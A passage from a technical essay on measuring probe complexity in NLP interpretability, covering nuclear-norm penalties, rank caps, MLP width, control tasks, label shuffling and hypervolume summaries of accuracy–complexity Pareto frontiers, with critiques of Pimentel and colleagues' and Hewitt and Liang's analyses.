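The norm can also differ between probes that make identical predictions. The matrix diag(3, 1) has norm 4, an equivalent rank-one matrix with rows (3, −1) and (0, 0) has norm 3.16, and another with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5) has norm 2.24. The last has the smallest norm of any probe with these predictions because its rows sum to zero. Any positive $\lambda$ pushes the optimum towards it. Without a penalty, the measured norm depends partly on the random initialisation.

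A more serious difficulty is that accuracy depends only on which tag has the highest score. Multiplying all the weights of the most accurate linear probe, including any bias, by 0.001 divides its nuclear norm by 1,000, but the probe still picks the same tag for every word, so its accuracy is unchanged. Strictly speaking, then, the accuracy–norm frontier is flat, because the best achievable accuracy is the same at every nuclear norm above zero.

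The published curves rise because Pimentel and colleagues plotted probes trained on the penalised cross-entropy, and shrinking a probe's weights makes it less confident, which raises the cross-entropy. Their curves show the probes that this training procedure selects at each penalty strength, which aren't necessarily the best probes possible at that norm. Plotting held-out cross-entropy against the norm would close the loophole, since a shrunken probe's lack of confidence would then count against it.

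Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge part of this distinction, writing that a rank cap limits the probe's capacity, while the norm penalty introduces a bias without changing that capacity. This is right for accuracy, but for cross-entropy the penalty works more like a cap, because the probe it selects fits the training data at least as well as any probe with an equal or smaller nuclear norm.

### Changing the scale of the representation

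Rescaling the representations changes the nuclear norm a probe needs, but not the rank. If every coordinate is ten times as large, weights a tenth the size give the same predictions with a tenth of the nuclear norm. On a plot of accuracy against norm, the enlarged vectors would therefore look much simpler to probe, though they contain the same information in the same arrangement.

Enlarging the vectors also changes the effect of the penalty. Training with $\lambda = 1$ on the enlarged vectors gives the same predictions as training with $\lambda = 0.1$ on the originals, so a shared list of $\lambda$ values covers different stretches of the two curves. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents the probing toolkit Probe-Ably, advises that the settings tried should cover a large part of the configuration space for the comparison between representations to be significant. For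 a norm penalty, the range of $\lambda$ needed to do this depends on the scale of the vectors.

Stretching only some coordinates also changes the nuclear norm. If the second coordinate of the "blind" vectors grows tenfold, diag(3, 1) becomes diag(3, 0.1), and the norm falls from 4 to 3.1. Recht and colleagues explain that the nuclear norm, unlike rank, depends on how one measures lengths and angles in the input and output spaces.

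Unlike rank, the nuclear norm is larger when a probe reads a direction along which inputs differ only slightly, because the probe needs large weights to turn those small differences into large differences in the scores. This seems a reasonable measure of difficulty within a single network, but when networks are compared, accidental differences in their overall scale affect the norm just as much.

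This makes the cross-model norm comparisons in *Pareto Probing* hard to trust. Pimentel and colleagues drew their random vectors from a standard normal distribution, so a random vector with 768 coordinates would typically have a length of about 28. The BERT and fastText vectors have whatever lengths pretraining gave them, and the paper doesn't describe standardising them.

The one-hot baseline is the most doubtful case because its word vectors were learned along with the probe, and the published objective penalises $W$ but not those vectors. Training can therefore enlarge the vectors and shrink $W$ by the same factor, which lowers the penalty without changing the predictions. Taken literally, the objective lets a one-hot probe make any predictions it otherwise could with a norm arbitrarily close to zero. BERT's vectors are frozen, so training can't rescale them. This difference may explain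 some of one-hot vectors' advantage under tight norm limits, but it can't explain all the evidence, because Pimentel and colleagues report a similar trend for rank caps, which don't depend on scale.

The simplest remedy is to standardise each coordinate to mean zero and variance one before training. This removes differences in overall scale but not in length, so a standardised vector of 768 coordinates is still about 1.6 times as long as one of 300. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. Invertible linear changes to the original vectors then no longer affect the norm, because after whitening they amount to a rotation, and rotations preserve singular values. However, the norm then penalises reading low-variance directions no more than high-variance ones, which removes its main advantage over rank. A sensible check is to draw the curves under more than one standardisation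 and see whether the ranking of the representations changes.

### The norm as a description length

Pimentel and colleagues also justify the penalty by minimum description length, which Voita and Titov had introduced to probing in 2020. The principle is to prefer the model that allows the shortest message describing both the model and the data. An efficient code uses a message of length $-\log p$ to describe something with probability $p$. The data therefore add the probe's cross-entropy to the length, and the weights add $-\log p(W)$, where $p(W)$ is a prior that sender and receiver agree on in advance. With a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\|W\|_*)$, the total length is the penalised objective plus a constant.

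The constant matters when comparing probes. For $k$ tags and vectors of length $d$, the prior's normalising factor adds $-kd\log\lambda$ to the message. With 17 tags and 768 coordinates, halving $\lambda$ increases this term by about 9,050 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). With 300 coordinates, the increase is about 3,535 nats. The penalised objective is therefore a description length only when $\lambda$ and the vector length are fixed. An accuracy–complexity curve varies $\lambda$, and a comparison of BERT with fastText varies the vector length.

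The prior that Pimentel and colleagues actually wrote down uses the square of the norm:

$$p(W) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_*^2\right)$$

They say that its logarithm recovers their complexity term, although the training objective contains the unsquared norm. This slip is fairly harmless because the two penalties lead to the same family of probes, at different values of $\lambda$. A non-zero probe that minimises the cross-entropy plus the squared penalty also minimises the original objective with $\lambda\|W\|_*$ in place of $\lambda$.

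Their next claim is wrong. They state that this prior is mathematically equivalent to a matrix normal distribution, the version of the bell curve for matrices, and base the claim on the equation

$$\|W\|_*^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^\top W)$$

after cancelling the common factor of $-\lambda/2$. But the trace on the right is the sum of the squared singular values, which is the squared Frobenius norm. The left side is the square of their sum. For diag(3, 1), the trace is 9 + 1 = 10 and the squared nuclear norm is (3 + 1)² = 16. In general,

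$$\|W\|_*^2 = \|W\|_F^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

so the two sides agree only if at most one singular value is non-zero, that is, only up to rank one. The gap can be large. For 16 equal singular values, the squared nuclear norm is 16 times the squared Frobenius norm.

With the parameters Pimentel and colleagues chose, the matrix normal distribution makes every weight an independent Gaussian with variance $1/\lambda$. Its negative logarithm is ordinary weight decay on $W$, and Kobayashi and colleagues recall that a Gaussian prior is the standard motivation for weight decay. This prior doesn't favour low rank. Among the three matrices of nuclear norm 4, it gives the shortest code to diag(2, 2), at 8 units, and the longest to diag(4, 0), the only one of rank one, at 16. A reader who relied on the equivalence and used a Gaussian prior would therefore be penalising the sum of squared weights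 instead of the nuclear norm.

The same erroneous formula appears in the paper that Pimentel and colleagues published in the 2020 conference proceedings, in the revised proceedings version and in their December 2023 preprint. The proceedings' web page lists both versions without noting a correction. If the probes minimised the stated objective, the error doesn't affect the experimental curves, because they don't use the prior.

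Pimentel and colleagues didn't rely much on the argument. They point out that the result always depends on the prior, and that one can "hack" the prior to favour particular probes. So they also measured how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels, which requires no prior over the weights.

### Does the penalty lower test accuracy?

Pimentel and colleagues expected their nuclear-norm penalty to reduce accuracy on new data, although researchers usually add a penalty to improve it. They regarded their linear probes as underfitting, so restricting them further should only make the predictions worse. They also cite a 2020 finding by Goldblum and colleagues that a bias towards small nuclear norms hurt generalisation, contrary to the common assumption that low-rank regularisation helps.

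The argument is plausible for a large treebank but less secure for a small one, because a full 17-tag probe on BERT has more than enough weights to overfit a few thousand training words. A moderate penalty might then raise test accuracy, which would make the unpenalised probe both more complex and less accurate than a penalised one. This is easy to check for each language by comparing training and test accuracy as $\lambda$ rises.

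Underfitting also determines whether the probe at $\lambda = 0$ has a meaningful norm. If some linear probe gives the correct label a strictly higher score than every other label for every training word, scaling up its weights always lowers the cross-entropy, so the loss has no minimum. The norm then grows for as long as training continues, so the complexity recorded for the unpenalised probe depends on when the researcher stopped training.

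## Varying hidden width and parameter count in nonlinear probes

No linear probe can detect whether two readings of a vector have the same sign, whatever its rank or nuclear norm. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can. With one hidden layer, an MLP probe computes

$$p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

The matrix $W_1$ and the bias $b_1$ turn the representation into $m$ numbers, the hidden units, where $m$ is the probe's width. The function $g$ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ and $b_2$ then turn the hidden units into tag scores.

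Four hidden units are enough to compare the signs of two readings, $x$ and $y$:

$$g(x+y) + g(-x-y) - g(x-y) - g(y-x) = |x+y| - |x-y|$$

The result is positive when $x$ and $y$ have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

Without $g$, the probe would multiply the representation by $W_2W_1$, a matrix of rank at most $m$. Width therefore limits an MLP much as a rank cap limits a linear probe, and an MLP of width 10 uses at most ten directions of the representation. On any finite set of words, it can reproduce every linear probe of rank 10, because a large enough bias $b_1$ keeps all the hidden units positive, and $g$ then changes nothing. It can also separate tags with curved or bent boundaries, which a linear probe cannot. Extra width remains useful beyond the number of tags, so a researcher can sweep width even for a yes/no property, where every rank cap allows the same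 predictions.

### Counting the parameters

With $k$ tags and vectors of length $d$, the probe has $m(d + k + 1) + k$ parameters, including biases. For 17 tags this gives:

| Probe | Parameters, d = 768 | Parameters, d = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, full rank | 13,073 | 5,117 |
| MLP, width 10 | 7,877 | 3,197 |
| MLP, width 32 | 25,169 | 10,193 |
| MLP, width 1,024 | 804,881 | 325,649 |

Neither an MLP of width 10 nor the full linear probe is a restricted version of the other, since the MLP can compare signs but the linear probe can use 16 directions instead of ten. A plot against parameter count would still show the MLP as simpler, because it has fewer parameters on 768-dimensional vectors. The count also grows with depth, as a second hidden layer of the same width adds 1,056 parameters at width 32 and 1,049,600 at width 1,024.

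As with rank-capped probes, the parameter count also depends on the length of the vectors, which the probe's designer didn't choose. A fastText probe on 300-dimensional vectors would need a width of about 79 to have as many parameters as a BERT probe of width 32. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units for every language model it probed, and its probes took input from 14 layers of both Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-31B. They had 46 million parameters on Qwen and 86 million on Gemma because Gemma's vectors are longer. *Does My Representation Capture X?* recommends comparing representations of equal length where possible, since probes on shorter vectors may reach their best accuracy at a lower complexity and so make those vectors look better than they are.

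Parameter count does not depend on the values of the weights. If the biases keep every hidden unit positive, a probe with 804,881 parameters computes a linear function. If 1,014 of its 1,024 hidden units have no effect on the scores, it computes a function that a probe of width 10 could also compute. Weight decay, dropout and the number of training steps can all change what a probe learns without changing the count. Measuring how much a probe can memorise in practice requires training it on data that it can fit only by memorising.

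### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang built a control task by assigning each word type a random tag and keeping that tag for every occurrence. If "blind" is assigned PREPOSITION, for example, it has that tag in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". No representation could have encoded these random tags in advance, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and store the tag itself. They drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones and tested the probe on new sentences. A probe can do well on words it saw in training, but it can only guess the tags of the rest. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

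They also built a control for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe picks each word's head from the words in its sentence. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

The vectors came from the first recurrent layer of ELMo, and the sentences from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus with 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes (bilinear ones for edges) with MLPs of one and two hidden layers. They tried the same values for width as for rank, with a default of 1,000. In separate runs they varied dropout, weight decay, the number of training sentences and the number of training steps. These are their tagging results, in per cent:

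| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Width 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

At the default settings, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Narrowing the MLP to ten hidden units lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. (The table caption lists this width as 10, but one passage in the text lists it as 45.) Even at width 10, the MLP memorises more than an unrestricted linear probe.

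Nonlinearity helped more with dependency edges. The default bilinear probe reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, a selectivity of 6.6. The MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about syntactic trees isn't available to a bilinear function. That seems plausible, but selectivity can't confirm it, because the MLP gained even more on the control task.

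Hewitt and Liang write that the default bilinear probe has a selectivity of 16.7, but their table gives that figure for the version with dropout of 0.4. So dropout worked well for this probe, and its accuracy on the real task rose to 90.4%. The weight-decay setting they selected instead gave 91.0% accuracy and a selectivity of only 7.9. Their claim that the chosen settings beat dropout in every case is therefore wrong for the bilinear probe, though it holds for the MLPs.

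Hewitt and Liang also examined the tagging errors of ten MLPs and ten linear probes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns inside noun phrases, such as "Kan.-based" in a company description. But they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that an MLP can detect the plural ending and the proper name separately, then combine them into a distinction the representation doesn't make. If this hypothesis is right, extra capacity could produce new errors as well as remove old ones.

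### Why width helped and dropout didn't

A probe that solves the control task has learned a rule that works on new sentences, such as answering PREPOSITION whenever "blind" appears. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, so there is no particular reason to expect methods that narrow the gap between training and test accuracy to prevent it.

Dropout sets a random share of the units to zero at each training step. If many units carry information about a word's identity, enough of them usually remain active for the probe to recognise the word and learn its tag. All 1,000 units are also active at test time, so dropout does not reduce what the trained probe can represent.

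A width of 10 permanently restricts the probe to ten numbers per word type, and for the control task $W_2$ must use them to sort thousands of word types into 45 arbitrary groups. The real tags are easier to fit into ten numbers because words with the same tag tend to have similar vectors, so one direction can separate many words at once. This probably explains why control accuracy fell so much further than real accuracy.

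Weight decay also worked on edge prediction, where a decay constant of 0.1 cut the MLP's control accuracy from 93.0% to 84.3% but its real accuracy only from 92.3% to 90.5%. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so a plot against parameter count would show them as equally complex.

Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, and Hewitt and Liang infer that the real task needs fewer examples than the control task. However, part of this increase arises because smaller training sets leave more of the test words unseen, and a probe cannot learn the random tag of a word that is not in its training data. For edge prediction, smaller training sets significantly reduced accuracy on the real task.

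### Selectivity also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang trained the same probes on ELMo's second recurrent layer and on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's context-free word vectors. The linear tagging probe gave these results:

| Representation | Real task | Selectivity | Implied control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 75.7 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 71.2 |
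| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 65.2 |

Probes on the first layer predict parts of speech 0.6 points more accurately than probes on the second. But the first layer is closer to the input, and the control results suggest that a probe can recognise words more easily there. Easier word recognition, rather than a better encoding of parts of speech, may explain the difference. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* says only that the result reopens the question of which layer encodes parts of speech better.

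An MLP predicted parts of speech about equally well from the untrained network (97.1%) and from ELMo's second layer (97.0%), so accuracy alone gives no evidence that training taught that layer anything about parts of speech. But the MLP's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer. The probe apparently relied less on word identity in the second layer, and therefore got more of its accuracy from something ELMo had learned.

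Subtracting the two accuracies is a rather crude correction, though. On the untrained network, the MLP's selectivity for edges was −9.0, so attaching words by three arbitrary rules was easier than finding their real heads. Selectivity depends on the difficulty of both tasks, so a value of 5 for both tagging and edges doesn't indicate equal reliance on memorisation.

### Memorising shuffled labels

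Pimentel and colleagues use a probe's ability to memorise as a complexity axis. They shuffle the labels across all the words in the training set and train the probe on them. The probe's accuracy on that same training set is its label-shuffled complexity. For dependency parsing they shuffle the heads within each sentence, so the result usually isn't a tree. The approach goes back to 2017 experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on shuffled labels.

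Label shuffling differs from a control task in two ways. First, a control task gives "blind" the same random tag everywhere, while label shuffling gives each occurrence its own. Second, Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy on new sentences, while Pimentel and colleagues used the training data. Only training accuracy is informative when every occurrence has an independent label, because nothing a probe memorises can help it with new words.

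The method gives any architecture a score between 0 and 1, which puts a linear probe, a narrow MLP and a five-layer MLP with dropout on the same axis. Pimentel and colleagues used it to compare 50 MLPs of varying depth, width and dropout for each representation. The score reflects regularisation and training length as well as size, provided the researcher trains on shuffled labels exactly as on real ones. It describes a training setup, whereas a nuclear norm describes one set of learned weights. The score resembles Rademacher complexity, a measure from learning theory of how well a family of functions can fit random labels on real inputs.

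The complexity scale doesn't start at zero, because a probe that always predicts the most common tag gets that tag's share of the shuffled labels right. If nouns are the most common tag and make up 20% of the words, this probe has a complexity of 0.2. Complexity also depends on the amount of data, since a probe that can memorise 5,000 labels may fail to memorise 200,000.

A more serious problem arises when the representations differ in how much context they hold. Suppose "blind" occurs ten times in the training data, and its most common shuffled label occurs three times. Under fastText all ten occurrences have the same vector, so the probe must give them the same label and can get at most three right. Under BERT they have ten different vectors, and a large enough probe can get all ten right. The same MLP can therefore receive a lower complexity on fastText than on BERT, even though only its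 input length differs. On a plot against label-shuffled complexity, this moves fastText's curve to the left and makes its probes look simpler.

Pimentel and colleagues also propose fully shuffled complexity, for which they scramble the word order before computing the representations and shuffle the labels as well. Scrambling removes regularities in real sentences that can help a probe tell one word from another. If a probe memorises much more from real sentences than from scrambled ones, it is exploiting those regularities. In English dependency parsing, the probes memorised much less from scrambled text. The comparison is uninformative for fastText and one-hot vectors because they don't depend on word order.

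### Automating the sweep with Probe-Ably

Probe-Ably, the toolkit from *Does My Representation Capture X?*, automates much of this work. It takes labels and vectors, trains linear and MLP probes at many settings, and plots accuracy and selectivity against complexity. It measures complexity by nuclear norm for linear probes and by number of parameters for MLPs. These measures have no common unit, so the plots can't show whether a particular MLP is more complex than a particular linear probe. Label-shuffled complexity could show this, but it would require training every probe a second time.

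The paper sensibly advises checking whether the plots show selectivity falling as complexity rises. If they do, the probe has become able to fit the control task, and its accuracy on the real task is less trustworthy from the point where the fall begins.

By default, however, Probe-Ably draws a random label for each example, whereas Hewitt and Liang drew one for each word type. No probe, however wide, can predict such labels better than chance on held-out examples. Selectivity measured this way would therefore track accuracy on the real task almost exactly and would not reveal memorisation. To run Hewitt and Liang's test, users can supply their own control labels, as the paper's case study on BERT did.

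Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, used Probe-Ably to train 50 linear probes and 50 MLPs on each of 12 versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The probes sorted words into six broad categories, such as biological object or cognitive event. The MLPs were at least as selective as the linear probes on all 12 versions. On RoBERTa-large, the most selective MLP reached 57% accuracy with a selectivity of 30 points, against 40% and 20 points for the most selective linear probe. Greater capacity therefore doesn't always lower selectivity, although the result is hard to compare with Hewitt and Liang's if the control labels followed Probe-Ably's default. Jullien and colleagues describe MLP complexity as hidden size, not parameter count. The two measures can rank probes differently when the number of layers varies, so published plots need to label which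 one they use.

### Probes on current language models

Most recent studies compare a linear probe with an MLP of one fixed width. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used an MLP with 64 hidden units and tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. They measured selectivity with a control task that gave each word form a random label. The linear probes were more selective on average, as Hewitt and Liang also found. Selectivity for inflection, such as past tense or plural, was between 0.4 and 0.6 in most models. For lexemes (recognising that "walked" is a form of "walk"), it was close to zero, even where accuracy was high.

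Li and Subramani interpret this as a sign that high lexeme accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so both the real task and the control can be solved by mapping each word to a memorised label. Their scores should therefore be similar whether or not the network groups "walk" with "walked". Control tasks work best when the property depends on context, as the tag of "blind" does.

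A probe's failure at a single width is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used an MLP with 1,024 hidden units, and even this probe failed in five cases. The paper concedes that a larger one might succeed. A sweep over widths would help, because accuracy that stays at chance from width 32 to 1,024 is better evidence of absence than one failure at 1,024.

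*What are They Thinking?* (2026) plots accuracy against probe size for models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with controls that randomise either the labels or the vectors. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained probes with widths up to 1,024 to predict how much of the task remained, using either real or shuffled labels. The gap in performance between the two sets of probes stayed large even at the greatest width, and they concluded that the probed layer carries information about progress.

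The conclusion is probably right, but the gap is weaker support than it looks. Bhardwaj and colleagues shuffled all the labels, so the gap on held-out recordings would be large at any width, for the same reason as with Probe-Ably's default. Only the error on the shuffled training data would show how much the probes can memorise. The gap also can't show which information the probe uses. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, a linear probe that had predicted progress very well gave almost the same output, so it had apparently relied on the images and ignored the instruction.

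A control therefore has to target the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of thought would work when patched into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe could learn only each position's success rate. Against this second control, selectivity (the difference in AUROC) was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers and averaged 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

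## Building the Pareto frontier and summarising it

A sweep over rank, nuclear norm or hidden width produces dozens of probes for each representation. A researcher can turn them into a curve and an area as follows:

1. Train a probe at every setting in a grid, with the same grid for every representation.
2. Record each probe's complexity and its accuracy on held-out words.
3. Sort the probes from simplest to most complex, with the more accurate first where complexities tie. Go down the list and keep a probe only if it is more accurate than every probe before it.
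4. Join the kept probes as a step function, so that the curve's height at complexity $c$ is the accuracy of the best probe with complexity $c$ or less.
5. Choose a maximum complexity $C$, compute the area under the steps up to $C$, and divide it by $C$.

Suppose the kept probes up to the bound have complexities $c_1 < \dots < c_m$ and accuracies $a_1 < \dots < a_m$. With $c_{m+1} = C$, the normalised area is

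$$H(C) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,(c_{i+1} - c_i)$$

*Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, by Auger, Bader and colleagues, gives the equivalent formula for two objectives, without the division by $C$. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) credits the measure to Zitzler and Thiele, who published it in 1998.

The normalised area $H(C)$ is also the expected accuracy of the best probe within a complexity limit picked at random between 0 and $C$. If no probe fits within the limit, the accuracy counts as zero.

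### Dominance between probes

Step 3 removes the dominated probes. Under the standard definition, which *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states for any number of objectives, probe $i$ dominates probe $j$ if

$$c_i \le c_j \quad\text{and}\quad a_i \ge a_j$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

Pimentel and colleagues use a looser wording, calling a probe Pareto optimal if no competing probe has both higher accuracy and lower complexity. Suppose three rank-2 probes reach accuracies of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.66, and the best rank-1 probe reaches 0.50. The standard definition keeps only the first of the three rank-2 probes, while the looser wording keeps all three because no lower-rank probe is more accurate. Ties in complexity are common in a rank sweep, where 50 tagging probes share at most 16 useful ranks, and rare when complexity is a continuous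 quantity such as the nuclear norm.

Their introduction gives a third version, in which Pareto-optimal probes are "both simpler and more accurate than all others", a description that at most one probe could meet.

The standard and looser definitions give the same area because, as *Novel algorithm to calculate hypervolume indicator of Pareto approximation set* (2007) explains, a dominated point's rectangle lies entirely inside the rectangle of the point that dominates it. The definitions do give different lists of frontier probes, so a researcher counting or inspecting them should use the standard one.

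### Dominance between representations

Suppose a rank sweep on two representations gives these accuracies:

| Representation | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

All eight probes are on the frontier of their own representation. Auger and colleagues extend dominance to sets. One set weakly dominates another if, for every point in the second, the first contains a point at least as good on both objectives. On a plot, the dominating representation's curve never falls below the other's. The curves of A and B cross between ranks 2 and 4, so neither dominates.

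Pimentel and colleagues also describe pooling the probes from all the representations and drawing a single frontier. They call every representation with a probe on this frontier "Pareto dominant" and the rest "Pareto dominated". A and B are both dominant, since the frontier's probes at ranks 1 and 2 come from A, and those at ranks 4 and 8 come from B.

However, a representation can be absent from the pooled frontier even if no single other representation dominates it. Suppose representation C scores 0.45, 0.65, 0.82 and 0.85. A beats it at the two lower ranks and B beats it at the two higher ones, so C has no probe on the pooled frontier. But C beats B at the lower ranks and A at the higher ones, so neither dominates it alone. C is "dominated" only in the sense that someone who can choose between A and B at each rank would never need it.

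When one representation's curve lies on or above another's everywhere, its area is at least as large for every bound. *HypE* (Bader and Zitzler, 2008) describes hypervolume as the only measure of a single set known to be strictly monotonic, meaning that a set that entirely dominates another always gets the better value. This is the main argument for choosing hypervolume over other summaries of the curve.

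The guarantee depends on the reference point, the corner from which one measures the area. For probes, this point has complexity $C$ and accuracy zero. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) calls the choice crucial, because the true frontier is sure to have the largest hypervolume only if all its points dominate the reference point. The monotonicity is strict only if $C$ also exceeds the complexity of every frontier probe. With $C = 8$, a rank-8 probe's step has no width, so raising B's accuracy at rank 8 from 0.90 to 0.99 would not change B's area.

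However, a larger area does not show that one representation dominates another, and when two curves cross, which one has the larger area depends on the bound.

### How the bound changes the order

Up to rank 8, the areas are

$$H_A(8) = \frac{0.50 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 2 + 0.80 \times 4}{8} = 0.638$$

$$H_B(8) = \frac{0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 2 + 0.85 \times 4}{8} = 0.625$$

so A is ahead. Up to rank 16, the rank-8 probes get a step eight units wide, and the areas become 0.729 for A and 0.763 for B. The lead changes at a bound of 9.25, although the probes are the same.

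As $C$ increases, the last step covers more of the range, so the normalised area approaches the representation's highest accuracy. When $C$ is small, only the simplest probes count. Changing the bound therefore moves the measure between judging by accuracy alone and judging by simplicity alone, both of which Pimentel and colleagues set out to avoid.

Complexity needs an upper limit, because the area is infinite without one. Pimentel and colleagues cut off the nuclear norm at 400 for tagging and arc labelling and at 700 for parsing, but give no reason for these values. The meaning of a norm of 400 also depends on the scale of the vectors.

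Rank has a more natural bound in the class ceiling, which is 16 for 17 tags. A researcher who has trained no probes above rank 8 should train the missing ranks before computing the area, because otherwise the rank-8 accuracy would stand in for half the range. Areas aren't directly comparable between treebanks with different ceilings.

Label-shuffled complexity can't exceed 1, so 1 is the obvious upper bound on complexity when computing the area. The scale starts at the most common tag's share of the labels, so the maximum area differs between languages. With a share of 0.2, even a perfect representation has an area of at most 0.8.

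Optimisation researchers' rules of thumb for the reference point can also rank A and B differently. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places the point a tenth of the frontier's range beyond its worst value on each objective. The pooled frontier of A and B runs from rank 1 to rank 8, so this gives $C = 8.7$, and A leads. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests going a full range beyond the worst value for people who prefer extreme solutions, which gives $C = 15$, and B leads.

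Both comparisons keep the accuracy floor at zero, the lowest possible accuracy, as *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning* also does. The two rules would raise this floor as well. A higher floor removes the same area from every representation if it is below the accuracy of all their probes. But the tenth-of-the-range rule would put it at 0.46, above B's rank-1 probe, which would then count as zero instead of negative. With $C = 8.7$, this would put B ahead by 2.148 to 2.132 before normalisation, a problem that a floor of zero avoids.

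These reversals also occur outside probing. *Dominance Move* (2017) compares two sets of solutions, the first of which has the larger hypervolume (44 against 40) when the reference point is (11, 9) but the smaller (48 against 49) when it is (10, 11).

### Logarithmic axes and straight lines

A researcher might reasonably consider the step from rank 1 to rank 2 a bigger change than the step from 15 to 16, and plot complexity on a logarithmic axis. Ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are then evenly spaced, and each doubling counts equally. From rank 1 to rank 8, the area for A is (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.667. The table compares this choice with others:

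| How the area is computed | A | B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, linear axis, up to rank 8 | 0.638 | 0.625 | A |
| Steps, linear axis, up to rank 16 | 0.729 | 0.763 | B |
| Steps, logarithmic axis, ranks 1 to 8 | 0.667 | 0.617 | A |
| Steps, logarithmic axis, ranks 1 to 16 | 0.705 | 0.688 | A |
| Steps, logarithmic axis, ranks 1 to 32 | 0.728 | 0.730 | B |
| Straight lines, linear axis, up to rank 8 | 0.668 | 0.681 | B |

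On the logarithmic axis A keeps its lead until the bound reaches about 29, because low ranks take up more of the plot.

Auger and colleagues study a weighted hypervolume, in which some parts of the plot count for more than others. A logarithmic axis is the special case in which the weight at complexity $c$ is proportional to $1/c$. They require the weight to have a finite integral over any bounded region, but the integral of $1/c$ diverges near zero, so a logarithmic axis needs both a lower and an upper bound. For rank, the lower bound is 1, the smallest useful rank. The nuclear norm has no smallest positive value, and each tenfold reduction in the lower bound adds as much width as the interval from 40 to 400.

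The last row of the table joins the frontier points with straight lines instead of steps, which puts B ahead even at rank 8. Straight lines include accuracies that no trained probe reached. Steps understate accuracy, since a rank-3 probe on B would probably score more than 0.60. B gains more from straight lines because its accuracy rises more than A's between ranks 2 and 8. Training probes at ranks 3, 5, 6 and 7 would remove most of the difference between the two methods.

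Pimentel and colleagues warn against presenting the area without the curve, and this example supports them. Saying that A is better at ranks 1 and 2 and B is better at ranks 4 and 8 is more informative than any row of the table. A paper that reports an area should also state the bounds, the axis and how it joined the points. *Does My Representation Capture X?* gives compatible advice to compare trends and put more trust in a difference that is consistent across a range of complexities.

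### What a λ sweep can reach

Researchers can set each probe's complexity directly with a rank cap, but with a nuclear-norm penalty they set only $\lambda$, and training determines the norm. Varying $\lambda$ may not reach every point on the frontier.

Let $\varphi(\tau)$ be the lowest training loss of any linear probe with nuclear norm at most $\tau$. *On a fixed-point continuation method for a convex optimization problem* (Fest, Heikkilä and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the loss and the penalty are both convex, $\varphi$ is convex and never increases. It also shows that every solution of the penalised problem lies on this curve. If another probe had a lower loss and no larger a norm, its loss plus $\lambda$ times its norm would also be lower, so the first probe would not have been a solution.

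Conversely, because the frontier is convex, every point on it minimises the penalised objective for some $\lambda$. A line through the point with slope $-\lambda$ lies on or below the whole curve. Training with that $\lambda$ therefore recovers the point, unless the frontier is straight there. Every point on a straight stretch has the same $\lambda$, and the optimiser returns just one of them. Averaging the weight matrices from the two ends of the stretch gives a probe in the middle.

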